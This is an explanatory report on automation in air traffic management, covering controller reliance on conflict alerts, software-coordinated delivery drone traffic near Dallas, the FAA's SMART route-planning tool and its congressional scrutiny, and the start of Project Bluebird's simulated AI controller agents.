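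The controller's role also differed. In ordinary traffic, the controller looks for conflicts first and the alert is a backup, which explains why many aircraft had already begun to turn. Many false alerts probably also concerned pairs that the controller was already watching, so they were easy to dismiss and were poor evidence of whether the next alert would be real. In the simulator, the controller used the aid to find conflicts and had to make up for its errors. Putting a better detector into service can therefore make the controller the backup, even if the written duties stay the same.

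### Less scanning, a weaker picture, misplaced trust and fading skill

Scanning is the easiest of the proposed mechanisms to measure, because an eye tracker records where a person looks. American en route controllers often work in pairs, with one talking to the aircraft and the other planning ahead. In one simulation, as the level of automation rose, the planning controller looked less at the radar display and more at the decision tool. Workload rose too, whereas Metzger and Parasuraman found that their reliable aid reduced it, so a tool does not automatically free up attention for monitoring.

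Between 2011 and 2012, aircraft in Swedish airspace lost separation even though an automatic conflict detection tool was working as designed. To look for an explanation, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues used eye trackers to study controllers in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management* (2014). They suggest that controllers face a trade-off between searching for conflicts themselves and examining those the tool presents. Eye trackers can measure how controllers divide their time, but the link to the earlier incidents is an inference.

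False alerts can cause missed conflicts even if the controller never loses trust in the tool, because they take time away from checking aircraft. Suppose a controller needs two seconds to check each of 30 aircraft, so a full sweep takes a minute. If alerts take up 20 seconds of every minute, the sweep takes 90 seconds. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 480 knots each close by 24 nautical miles in that time, compared with 16 miles in a minute.

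Controllers can also look at an aircraft without noticing what is wrong. They speak of having "the picture", an understanding of where every aircraft is and where it will be in a few minutes. Researchers call this situation awareness and divide it into noticing things, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. In *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, Li, Li and Lyu (2025) looked for signs of failures in each part in the eye movements of controllers who missed warnings, and found distinct gaze patterns. A random forest, a program that takes a vote among many decision trees, distinguished four types of detection with 80 percent precision, so about one in five of its labels was wrong. A supervisor who used it to tell when a controller had missed something would get frequent false alarms.

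The same study found that continuous warnings made people less aware of the warnings themselves but better at projecting what would happen. Controllers may stop noticing a warning that stays on the screen but still use its information to plan. This makes it harder to choose an alert design, because the alert people notice most may not be the one that best helps them understand the traffic.

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a tool, but they usually infer misplaced trust from a failure to check it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed such studies and concluded that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. Carelessness is therefore a poor explanation. If a detector has been right for months and three pilots are calling, a controller can reasonably answer them instead of checking it, and telling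 the controller to be more vigilant doesn't leave time for both.

A controller who rarely searches for conflicts gets little practice, so the skill of finding them could plausibly fade. This would take months or years, so a short simulator experiment cannot measure it. Researchers would have to follow controllers for years after a new tool arrived and occasionally measure how well they worked without it.

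### Making the machine easier to check or easier to accept

One remedy is to show the aid's information on the radar display, so that controllers can check the aid without taking their attention off the traffic. Parasuraman and Metzger report that an aid integrated in this way improved conflict detection. They compared a simple visual version, an enhanced one and one that added sound. They expected the enhanced version to make the prediction more transparent and reduce the need to search. They expected the sound to bring controllers' attention back while the controllers exchanged text messages with pilots.

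Transparency could also help controllers notice silent errors, if the display shows what the aid assumes. For example, an aid might project an aircraft straight ahead although the controller has just told the pilot to turn right. A controller who can see the projected line will know that the lack of an alert doesn't show that the aircraft is free of conflicts. An aid that only flashes when it finds a conflict doesn't give the controller this information.

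The FAA faced this choice in practice with its conflict probe. The probe's warnings appeared only on the planning controller's screen, which someone working a busy sector alone hardly looks at. Moving the warnings to the radar screen would make them easier to see, but according to Rein and colleagues, controllers generally thought the probe produced far too many false or nuisance alerts. On the radar screen, those alerts could distract controllers from the traffic.

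Other researchers have tried to make a machine's solutions resemble the controller's own. When two aircraft are in conflict, one controller may prefer to turn the first behind the second and another to change an altitude, and both solutions can be safe. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) explored whether controllers are more willing to accept automation that adapts to such individual preferences. "Strategic conformance" is the match between the machine's way of solving a problem and the person's.

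MAHALO, a European research project, built a machine learning system that detects and resolves en route conflicts, and tested how controllers worked with it. *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, reports that controllers were more open to a system whose solutions matched the ones they preferred and that did not add to their workload. They were less willing to accept every proposal or to act on the system's output without inspecting it first.

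However, controllers' acceptance of a system is not evidence that they will catch its errors. If a system has learned that a controller likes to turn aircraft to the right, and it proposes a right turn that leads towards a third aircraft, the controller may find that proposal harder to doubt than an unfamiliar one. The same risk applies to anyone who approves a machine's recommendations, including the traffic managers who use SMART. A useful test would include unsafe proposals, half in the controller's own style and half in another, and count how many of each the controller rejected. The reluctance to act without inspection that MAHALO found is encouraging, but it may weaken after months of good advice.

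### Giving people part of the work

Another approach is to let controllers keep doing some of the work. In one set of experiments, control alternated between periods with automation and periods without. In the manual periods, controllers performed better if the automation had been gathering or analysing information for them. But they did worse on a second task, which researchers use to estimate spare mental capacity, while the automation was analysing information or making decisions. The benefit therefore depends on which part of the job is automated and on whether controllers have enough spare mental capacity to work with the automation.

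The machine and the controller can also share the traffic at the same time. When researchers gave the automation one sector and a human controller the next, most of the participating controllers rejected the arrangement and preferred to divide flights by how much they interacted with other traffic. The machine can then take flights that cross no other flight's path, while the controller handles those likely to conflict. This keeps people practised in finding and resolving conflicts, but the program that divides the flights can also go wrong. If it classes a flight as simple and a thunderstorm then forces that flight to turn, the controller may have to take over an aircraft they haven't been watching.

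### Software that checks the other tools

If people are poor at watching a reliable machine, another program could watch it instead. AISA, a European project led by Tomislav Radisic of the University of Zagreb, built a prototype to do this. CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness* describes a system based on a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts about the traffic. The program draws conclusions from these facts and compares those conclusions with the output of other tools.

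For example, a conflict tool might warn that a climbing aircraft will meet another at 36,000 feet. If the graph contains a clearance that stops the climb at 35,000 feet, the planned paths keep the aircraft the required 1,000 feet apart, and the program can mark the warning as doubtful. But the aircraft will stay apart only if the pilot levels off. If the program silenced such warnings, the controller would not be warned when a pilot misheard the clearance and kept climbing. It is safer to leave the warning on the screen and have the program tell the controller why it may be false.

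Radisic says that in simulations with air traffic controllers, the system worked as expected and reacted to outputs that did not match reality, which the controllers were sometimes unable to do. That supports giving the monitoring to a machine, since a program can check every output even when a controller would be bored or busy. But CORDIS gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how many correct outputs the system flagged. Each of these false alarms would take up the controller's time.

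The project generated its knowledge graph automatically from available aviation data. If that data includes the radar tracks that the conflict tool uses, the checker is not fully independent. A controller who heard the same wrong altitude from both programs would then have even less reason to look for an error.

The controllers were least happy with how the system delivered its information. They generally disliked its pre-recorded voice messages because they expected only pilots to talk to them, and some found that the messages came too early. Radisic envisaged a visual display instead, and the team still had to work out when each message should appear.

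## Drone traffic managed by software without a controller

Around Dallas, software rather than a controller keeps the delivery drones of competing companies apart. Before each flight, the operator's software compares the planned route with other operators' routes and changes it if it overlaps with any of them. The FAA planned this arrangement for flights up to 400 feet in uncontrolled airspace.

The system was meant mainly to stop drones hitting each other, according to Virginia Tech's *First management system for drone traffic soars* (2025). In 2024 the FAA authorised the delivery companies Zipline and Alphabet's Wing to share the area under its oversight. In May 2025 Wing began coordinating flights there with Flytrex, another delivery company. Flytrex said that 17 operators and service suppliers had joined the national programme by January 2026 (McNabb, 2026, *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero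 Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*).

### How the companies agree on flight plans

The companies follow a common standard, ASTM International's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548, 2021). It represents a flight as one or more volumes of airspace, each with a start and end time. A delivery route becomes a chain of volumes along the planned path, while a field survey may need just one for the whole flight. The operator makes the volumes large enough to allow for navigation and steering errors, and adds time for wind and late departures, so other companies can check for overlaps without knowing how accurately the drone flies.

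Each operator uses a service supplier, which can be its own software. The supplier queries a shared directory that holds each plan's approximate location and the contact details of the supplier managing it. The directory uses a coarse map, so it lists every plan that overlaps and some that are only close. The supplier then requests the exact boxes from the other suppliers and compares them with its own. In this standard, a conflict means that two boxes share at least one point in space and their times overlap, even though the drones themselves might pass well apart.

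The regulator sets priorities that determine which flight must change. If medical flights rank above deliveries, for example, deliveries must be planned around them. Where the regulator forbids overlaps between flights of equal priority, the later plan must change. The supplier can choose how to avoid a conflict. It then registers the plan, which becomes "accepted", and the operator "activates" it when the flight is about to start.

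Two suppliers could check the same empty airspace at the same moment and both conclude that it was free. To prevent this, every version of a plan has a unique number, and a supplier registering a plan must submit the current numbers of the relevant existing plans. If another plan has appeared or changed since the supplier checked, the supplier lacks the right number and the directory refuses the registration. This check does not show whether a drone is following its current plan.

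### Two flights that cross

Suppose operator A's drone takes off at 12:00:30 and flies east at 20 metres per second. After 4.8 kilometres, at 12:04:30, it should cross the path of operator B's northbound drone. A's box around the crossing is 400 metres long and extends from 60 to 90 metres above the ground. The drone needs 20 seconds to fly through it, and A has added 20 seconds before and after, so the box lasts from 12:04:00 to 12:05:00. A registered its plan first, and both flights have the same priority.

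| B's plan at the crossing | Height | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 70–100 m | 12:04:30–12:05:30 | conflict, because the boxes overlap for 30 seconds |
| Leave 40 seconds later | 70–100 m | 12:05:10–12:06:10 | accepted |
| Fly higher | 91–121 m | 12:04:30–12:05:30 | accepted, just below the limit of 400 feet (122 m) |

A gap of one metre between the boxes is enough because the boxes already include the safety margins. A box starting at exactly 90 metres would touch A's box and count as a conflict.

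B chooses to leave later. A's drone then meets an unexpected headwind of 4 metres per second that slows it to 16 metres per second. It stays on its line but reaches the crossing at 12:05:30, half a minute after its box has expired. B's drone, flying at 15 metres per second, is then 150 metres away and due ten seconds later. Both companies planned correctly, but the drones could come dangerously close if the wind delayed A's slightly more or B's slightly less.

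If A's earlier boxes had the same margins, the drone would first have overstayed one at about 12:02:20, so a monitor could have given a warning about three minutes before the crossing. The standard describes a service that compares the drone's reported position with its boxes. If the drone is outside them, or its reports stop for too long, the flight becomes "nonconforming". A's supplier then adds a box covering where the drone may go, even if it overlaps B's plan, and alerts B's supplier.

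The flight can become "activated" again once the drone is inside a plan with no forbidden overlaps. If that takes too long, or the operator loses control, the flight becomes "contingent". The supplier then replaces the flight's boxes with the area the drone might reach, and the flight cannot return to normal status.

New flights must plan around A's extra box, but the standard does not cover last-minute separation between drones, so B has to decide for itself whether its drone should turn, wait or continue. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) argues that this kind of separation remains under-specified. Existing concepts do not define a radio channel between drones, a message format or a maximum message age.

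A supplier can also offer coordination without live monitoring. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, a summary of a Virginia Tech report, describes the first American deployment as combining conflict detection with "aggregate" monitoring, which measures how well an operator's drones stay inside their boxes over many flights. Aggregate monitoring can reveal that an operator regularly allows too little time for wind, but it would not warn B about A's late drone.

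### What the Dallas flights show

In January and February 2026, Wing and Flytrex made about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace at Little Elm and Wylie, near Dallas. Both flew on 30 of 31 active days, and their combined daily flights roughly tripled from January to February. In Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. McNabb reports that Flytrex said the software had deconflicted every flight plan and there had been no airspace conflicts.

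These figures are good evidence that two companies' programs can exchange plans reliably in a busy area, but weaker evidence about collisions. If "conflict" means what it does in the standard, software that refuses overlapping plans will produce a count of zero even if the drones often stray from those plans. McNabb's article doesn't say how often drones left their boxes or how close they then came to others, which would be more useful to know. Even if "zero conflicts" meant no dangerous encounters, a count of zero in 8,000 flights would be compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 2,700.

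### How much risk coordination can remove

ASTM estimates that planning drone flights around each other reduces the probability of a mid-air collision by a factor of roughly 100 to 1,000. The reduction depends mainly on how many drones take part and how often they depart from their plans.

A simple model shows why. Let *q* be the share of the drones that a participating drone meets that also take part, and *e* the share of the time that each participating drone spends outside its plan. If coordination prevents every collision between drones that follow their plans and none of the others, then

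share of collision risk that remains = (1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − (1 − *e*)²).

| Drones taking part | Time outside the plan | Risk that remains | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 500-fold |
| 100% | 1% | 2% | about 50-fold |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.2% | about 80-fold |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10.2% | about 10-fold |

If one drone in ten is outside the system, the other operators can gain almost nothing by flying more accurately. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, cites an FAA forecast of more than a million commercial drones and 1.87 million recreational ones in the United States for 2025. Many of these never fly near a delivery route, so *q*, the share of drones outside the system, depends on local traffic, and nobody can calculate it from the national totals.

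Safety also depends on how much time drones spend outside their plans. The safety guarantees of *SkyTrakx* (2020), a toolkit for simulating and verifying drone traffic rules, hold only if drones stay within their declared airspace volumes. *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM* derives the conditions under which departures from plans are so common that coordination alone cannot meet the safety target. Under those conditions, operators need live monitoring and possibly other ways of keeping drones apart.

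### Detecting aircraft that have not shared a plan

Crewed aircraft do not normally register in the system, so every drone operator needs a separate way to avoid them. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* lists the options as human observers or a detect-and-avoid system that the agency has evaluated. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight, and most relied on receiving ADS-B, the position broadcasts from other aircraft.

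ADS-B can detect an aircraft several miles away, but only if the aircraft is broadcasting. Many gliders and crop dusters have no transmitter, and some military and police flights may switch theirs off. Hills can also block the signal at low altitude. Pilots' groups told GAO that drones should therefore carry a second kind of sensor or use ground radar. But cameras can confuse birds with aircraft, microphones pick up wind and road noise, and ground radar may have a short range. Drone companies added that extra equipment makes a drone heavier, and so more dangerous if it hits something.

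Delivery drones generally cannot use ADS-B to detect one another. American rules largely prohibit small drones from transmitting ADS-B signals, partly because so many drones could overload the frequency. The FAA has funded a collision-avoidance system for small drones, related to the one for crewed aircraft, but work to adapt it to delivery flights is at an early stage. Until such equipment is available, keeping delivery drones apart depends heavily on their flight plans.

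A drone that navigates by GPS can drift out of its assigned airspace while reporting that it is inside. The positions that aeroplanes broadcast over ADS-B also come from GPS, so false GPS signals could move the drone, give its monitor a false position and corrupt the reported position of a nearby aeroplane at the same time. FAA officials told GAO that a camera, microphone or radar would still be available in such a case.

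### Tests between suppliers

Two programs can both follow the standard and still disagree. If A's box ends at 12:05:00 and B's begins at the same instant, one program might treat this as an overlap and another might not. It would be more dangerous if one program measured height from the ground and the other from sea level, because both could then accept plans that put the drones at the same height.

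Automated tests are meant to expose such differences before suppliers handle real flights. The FAA tested parts of the standard in the field with six industry suppliers from July 2022 to April 2023, according to its *UFT Final Report*. A new supplier in the current programme must submit a passing report from tests by InterUSS, an open-source software project.

In these tests, a mock supplier plans flights and checks how the real one responds. One report published by InterUSS, for an unnamed supplier, includes six attempts to register or change a plan without the overlapping plans' current numbers. The directory refused all six, but accepted an overlapping plan that came with the right numbers. The report marks the scenarios in which another supplier has gone offline as "not tested", so a passing result for normal operation does not show whether the supplier could handle such an outage.

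The directory runs as several synchronised copies, so suppliers can switch to another if one fails. If the copies run the same software, a fault in it could stop all of them, as happened with NATS's flight-plan program. If a supplier fails, its customers cannot activate new flights. That is safe for drones on the ground, but those already in the air still have to land, and other operators may lose access to their positions.

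### What the regulator can check

The FAA evaluates suppliers and issues letters of acceptance, which it distinguishes from certification. It does not approve each flight. The FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template* requires suppliers to keep their service data for at least 45 days and hand it over within three business days of a request. Suppliers must also alert operators to faults during a flight.

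The FAA can use these records to reconstruct an incident that someone reports promptly, but they are less useful for finding a rare error that nobody has noticed. National Highways counted wrong speed-camera activations going back more than four years, whereas a drone supplier could have deleted almost all the equivalent data after that long. The aggregate monitoring might reveal a pattern sooner, provided the operator's position data were correct. In a project for the FAA, ResilienX's *Security and Performance Monitoring for UTM Ecosystems* also demonstrated near-real-time monitoring of the connected services.

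The records could also help with disputes over access. The earlier plan usually gets priority, so a company could reserve more airspace than it needs, or reserve it for longer than it needs. The standard encourages tight reservations but sets no requirements for fairness. It does require suppliers to log information that could support fairness rules later.

### American and European rules

American drone operators still need waivers or exemptions to fly beyond their pilots' sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would replace case-by-case permission with general rules for these flights. The proposal also includes Part 146, which covers companies that supply traffic data and other automated services. A final rule was due by 7 December 2026 and had been under White House review since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Part 146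 was presumably waiting for the same decision.

In April 2026, the FAA announced how it would use a broader power to waive its regulations. According to Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority*, applicants for these waivers must still make a safety case but do not have to show a public benefit.

The European Union's regulation for U-space, Europe's equivalent, has applied since January 2023, but only in airspace that a member state designates for it. An authorisation service checks each flight plan for conflicts, generally before take-off. *Integrating Vertidrome Management Tasks into U-space* (2023) also describes alerts during flight, based on the drones' current movement and probable intentions. Such alerts could warn B about A's late drone even if neither operator had noticed the delay, provided the position reports were accurate.

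### Who must give way

Pilots object most strongly to the proposed right-of-way rules. Today, small drones must give way to all other aircraft. Under the proposal, a drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position. *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026) lists exceptions for busy controlled airspace, the most densely populated areas, and aircraft landing or taking off at airports and heliports. More than half of the original comments concerned right of way, and the FAA reopened the consultation in early 2026 to ask about it (AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*).

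Commenters said that priorities that varied from place to place would confuse pilots, and questioned whether crewed aircraft could yield to drones in practice. A light aircraft at 100 knots and a drone at 20 metres per second flying towards each other close at about 70 metres per second, so a pilot who spots the drone at 500 metres has about seven seconds to recognise it and turn. When an advisory committee suggested a similar rule in 2022, the FAA doubted that aircraft without ADS-B, or with it switched off for police or defence missions, could reliably give way.

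The FAA intends drone operators and air traffic services to coordinate mainly through software links, without routine voice contact. If a drone strays towards an airport, its operator's software must get a warning to the controller, who may have no pilot to call. GAO found that the FAA had not set out clear roles or milestones for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft, and the Department of Transportation accepted GAO's recommendation to do so.

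The FAA's answer for light aircraft is a cheap portable transmitter that would preserve the pilot's right of way. Some pilots object that the authorities could use it to track them or enforce noise rules. Tests in 2024 found that its signal could be weakened by the aircraft's structure and by where and how the pilot mounted it, and that these losses could compound. A pilot could therefore expect drones to give way while a drone on the side where the signal was weak received nothing.

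## SMART: the American tool that recommends routes for people to approve

SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, is a planning tool for airline traffic. It forecasts where too many flights will need the same airspace or runway, and recommends other routes or departure times. The FAA launched it on 21 September 2026 in the airspace around Washington's three main airports, Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington, and expanded it nationwide on 10 November. SMART's recommendations take effect only if people approve them, whereas the drone companies' software around Dallas changes flight plans by itself.

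### What SMART predicts and recommends

SMART uses about 200 data streams. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* lists airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions among them. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Phillip Buckendorf, who heads the company that makes the tool, adds winds, turbulence and runway closures. Controller staffing is another input. SMART uses these data to predict traffic and bottlenecks hours, days or weeks ahead, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*, and it revises its forecasts as conditions change.

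The fact sheet says that SMART identifies "potential conflicts". FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford calls them "scheduling conflicts" in the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract. An example would be 45 flights due in one hour at an airport that can land 36. Unlike conflict alert, SMART does not deal with individual pairs of aircraft, so a controller would still have to separate two aircraft if its plan put them on crossing courses at the same height. Its mistakes would therefore mostly waste time and fuel, although a bad plan can also give a controller too many aircraft at once. FedScoop describes the tool's purpose as reducing delays and cancellations, not improving safety.

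The maker, Air Space Intelligence, won the 12-year, $875 million contract on 22 June, 13 weeks before the launch. Six days earlier, an FAA adviser had said that details of key functions still needed defining, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026). He described a "bounded introduction" limited to traffic at 24,000 feet and above. However, *FAA Picks ASI For Air Traffic Management Software* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Alaska, Delta and United already used the company's Flyways planning software.

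### One recommendation and its reviewers

Suppose that at 13:00 SMART predicts thunderstorms between 16:00 and 18:00 on the usual route from Tampa to Washington. It recommends a route farther west for a flight due to leave Tampa at 15:00.

The recommendation first goes to specialists at a single SMART centre near Washington, which is staffed around the clock. According to Nelson, in *The FAA Expanded Its AI Air Traffic Tool to All 22 Centers*, they validate the data. They could compare the storm forecast with another one, or phone an airport to confirm that a runway is closed. They cannot work out by hand whether the route is the best choice among thousands of flights, so they can judge only whether the inputs are right and the result looks sensible.

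If they agree, they pass the recommendation to the national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. Its staff manage traffic across the country and can see whether other flights are already heading west to avoid a different storm. They still have the FAA's older traffic flow system, which presumably gives them a partly separate source of information. The SMART contract also covers that system's replacement, Flow Management Data and Services, whose data SMART is to use. Once the replacement is in service, one company's platform will supply both the recommendation and the information staff check it against. Staff will no longer have to switch between screens, but their check will be less independent.

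Managers at the local facility do the last review and can accept or reject the change. They know things that may be missing from the 200 streams, such as that a controller has just gone home ill, but they know less about the storm 500 miles away or the reason for the new route.

Published descriptions of this chain give no time limit for any step. If the airline must settle the Tampa flight's fuel by 14:15, the three reviews have a total of an hour and a quarter. There would be much less time to review a change for an aircraft already in the air.

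Three reviews also catch fewer errors than one might expect if the reviewers rely on the same information. Suppose each reviewer alone would catch half of all bad recommendations. If their judgements are independent, one bad recommendation in eight gets past all three, but up to half may get through if they all look at the same wrong data. Each reviewer may also check less carefully because two others are checking.

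Airlines review some recommendations too. Bedford said in October that the FAA would give airlines recommendations about their own schedules, according to CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026). An airline's dispatchers know how much fuel an aircraft carries and which passengers have connections, so they can catch problems that the FAA's staff cannot. Days before the launch, airlines could not find out whether they could opt out, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool panicked* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

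So far the reviewers have probably had plenty of time to check each recommendation. The FAA counted 180 rerouted flights in the first 50 days, or fewer than four a day. If SMART recommended 1,000 changes a day, mostly within 16 busy hours, each review stage would receive about one a minute. At five minutes a check, each stage would need about five people working without a break, and more in a storm, when many recommendations arrive together. The experiments on controllers found that busy people tend to check a reliable aid less, so reviewers could start approving changes out of habit during storms, when the forecasts are hardest to make.

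### The 180 flights

The FAA reported on 10 November that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel (AVweb). The savings total 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons. The agency's best example was a flight from Tampa to Dallas that was 42 minutes shorter, according to NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*.

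Press reports of the announcement do not say what the FAA measured the ten minutes against. If it used the route in the original flight plan, the figure may overstate SMART's contribution. Controllers often offer shortcuts in the air, and dispatchers may find a better route themselves, some of them with software from the same company. If a controller would have saved the flight six minutes anyway, SMART added only four. The figure could also understate the contribution, because a flight that stayed on its original route might have circled for half an hour.

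How the FAA chose the 180 flights also matters. If they are all the flights that changed route on SMART's advice, the average already includes any that lost time. If they are only the flights that gained time, the average would be positive however poor the advice was. For example, another 120 flights that each lost 15 minutes would cancel the whole gain. The FAA's figures also omit how many recommendations the reviewers rejected and whether the rerouted flights delayed anyone else.

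A randomised trial would give a fairer comparison. Once the reviewers approve a recommendation, a computer could randomly assign it to be passed on or only recorded. Withholding a recommendation would at worst cause some delay. If flight times vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, a trial with 90 flights rerouted and 90 left alone would estimate the saving with a margin of error of about 4.4 minutes either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a ten-minute saving from no saving. The first 50 days produced enough flights for such a trial.

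This trial would still miss delays that rerouted flights cause to other flights. To measure those, the FAA could use SMART on randomly chosen days and compare the total delay of all flights on those days with the total on other days, but at the present scale the effect would be too small to detect. The reported savings come to 36 minutes a day, or about one second per flight if the Washington area handles 2,000 flights a day.

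### Errors that could pass all the reviews

Bad input data could produce a silent error. If each of the 200 streams were wrong for a thousandth of the time, and the faults were unrelated, at least one stream would be wrong 18 percent of the time. Most of these faults would hardly matter. Software can easily detect a stream that stops, but one that keeps repeating an old value is harder to notice. For example, if the staffing data still list a controller who has left, SMART may overestimate how many flights a sector can take. Nobody can check 200 streams by eye, so the tool needs automatic checks on the age of each value and a second source for the important ones.

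The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause of the November ground stop, noting that the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system (AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout*). That separation helps protect radar and radio from errors in SMART, but SMART is still exposed to errors in its own data. A network failure may corrupt some of that data, including aircraft positions.

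In unusual weather, the forecast can be wrong even when every input is correct. SMART uses machine learning to make predictions, according to Davis in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* Such a program learns from past cases, and rare storms provide few of them. Suppose it forecasts a gap between two storms, and the reviewers send 20 flights towards it. If the storms merge, all 20 need new routes at about the same time. Staff could limit how many flights depend on one forecast, but some aircraft would then fly farther than necessary whenever the forecast was right.

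Bedford told Congress on 1 December about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners find other routes, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. The FAA could test this by running the tool on that day's data, without later corrections. It would also need to test days when a threatening storm faded, because a tool that routes traffic around every possible storm would have avoided this one too.

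Many small reroutes can also add up to a large problem. In this example, a sector can take 40 flights an hour and expects 34. Within a quarter of an hour, SMART recommends moving ten flights into it, and reviewers consider each one separately:

| What the count of expected flights includes | Flights shown to the last reviewer | Flights that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 34 original flights | 35 | 44 |
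| Each change once a facility accepts it | between 35 and 44 | up to 44 |
| Each change as soon as SMART recommends it | 44 | 44, or fewer if facilities reject some |

The third method is the safest, but it keeps counting flights on rejected routes until SMART receives each rejection, so it may turn away aircraft that the sector could take. Even this method fails if airlines' own software sends flights towards the same gap in the weather and the FAA learns of them only when the airlines file their plans. The drone directory around Dallas deals with a similar problem by refusing any plan based on an outdated list of other flights. The published descriptions of SMART do not mention a similar check.

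### The dispute over testing and training

The objections in Congress have come from Democrats. Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National, called for the tool's suspension on the day it started. He said he had learned that controllers had no part in its design and no training before the launch, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bedford eased some of Beyer's worries. But a week later he helped lead a letter asking the FAA to pause.

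In their letter, the lawmakers asked for safety evaluations, including of how SMART would perform in severe weather or when equipment failed (AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*). They also asked what standards the tool had to meet during a planned 90-day evaluation, and who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an accident. According to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, they had heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days beforehand, or not at all.

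Twenty-three House Democrats asked GAO on 13 October to examine the FAA's risk assessments and performance standards. They also questioned why the FAA had started in some of the country's busiest airspace, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. A simpler region would have been a more cautious choice, though it would have given the tool less congestion to relieve.

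Their fear that SMART might "hallucinate" safety-critical information is less apt, because the word usually describes statements invented by generative AI, such as chatbots, and Davis reports that SMART is not generative. But a predictive program can still produce wrong forecasts with high confidence. Shepardson's *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called the tool essentially "dumb AI". That description doesn't show that the forecasts are good, though it may reassure people who fear a machine in charge.

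The controllers' union, NATCA, said it had not been involved in the design, testing or implementation, and so could not speak to the effect on its members (WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*). It did not claim that the tool was unsafe or that nobody had tested it. Responding to the general anxiety, Buckendorf said that traffic managers use the tool, not controllers, and that "the machine never makes a decision". The designers might therefore have consulted traffic managers first, but controllers handle the rerouted flights and would be the first to notice an overloaded sector. His answer also places responsibility on reviewers who can each check only part of a recommendation.

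According to Davis, officials said that phased testing, staff training and assessments came before the national expansion. On 24 November, two dozen House Democrats complained that the FAA had expanded SMART on day 50 of the 90 and asked for the data that justified it. They also cited reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. If it did, it was discouraging the people most likely to spot early errors. The agency declined to comment and said it would answer the lawmakers directly.

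Bedford gave the FAA's fullest public answer at the hearing on 1 December. He said the agency was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded it because companies wanted to test routes outside the capital region. By his account, the expansion was a larger trial and did not show that the tool had passed the first one. When Representative Hank Johnson asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand, Bedford named none. He mentioned a safety officer assigned to the project and the tool's separation from controllers' systems.

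The separation is a safeguard because SMART cannot turn an aircraft or silence a radar. The October letter's concern about "life or death" decisions therefore overstates what the tool does. The request for benchmarks is better founded, since without them neither Congress nor the FAA can say what result would count as failure. The length of the evaluation is also a weakness. If the 90 days run from the launch, they end around 20 December, before the worst of the winter and months before the summer thunderstorms. The FAA would need to test the tool again in those seasons, against standards it had already published.

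## Project Bluebird: testing AI agents as trainee controllers

SMART leaves the separation of aircraft to controllers. Project Bluebird, a British research project, is developing programs, called agents, that could take on part of that job, and examines them on an adapted version of the course for human trainees. The partners are NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The team has more than 40 experts, according to NATS's *Project Bluebird*. Each agent reads the positions and flight plans of the aircraft in a sector and issues instructions to climb, descend, turn or change speed. The agents directed only simulated aircraft in the published examinations. Both agents examined failed on safety, although the instructors' published comments record no loss of separation.

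### The simulated airspace

The simulation covers the airspace above 19,500 feet that the London Area Control Centre handles. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) calls it a digital twin, meaning a simulation kept up to date with data from the real system. The data cover more than 20 million flights since 2016. An agent can control one or more of the 32 sectors while aircraft elsewhere repeat their recorded flights. A single sector runs at about 50 times real speed and the simplest exercises at up to 200 times, so agents that learn by trial and error can practise for thousands of hours.

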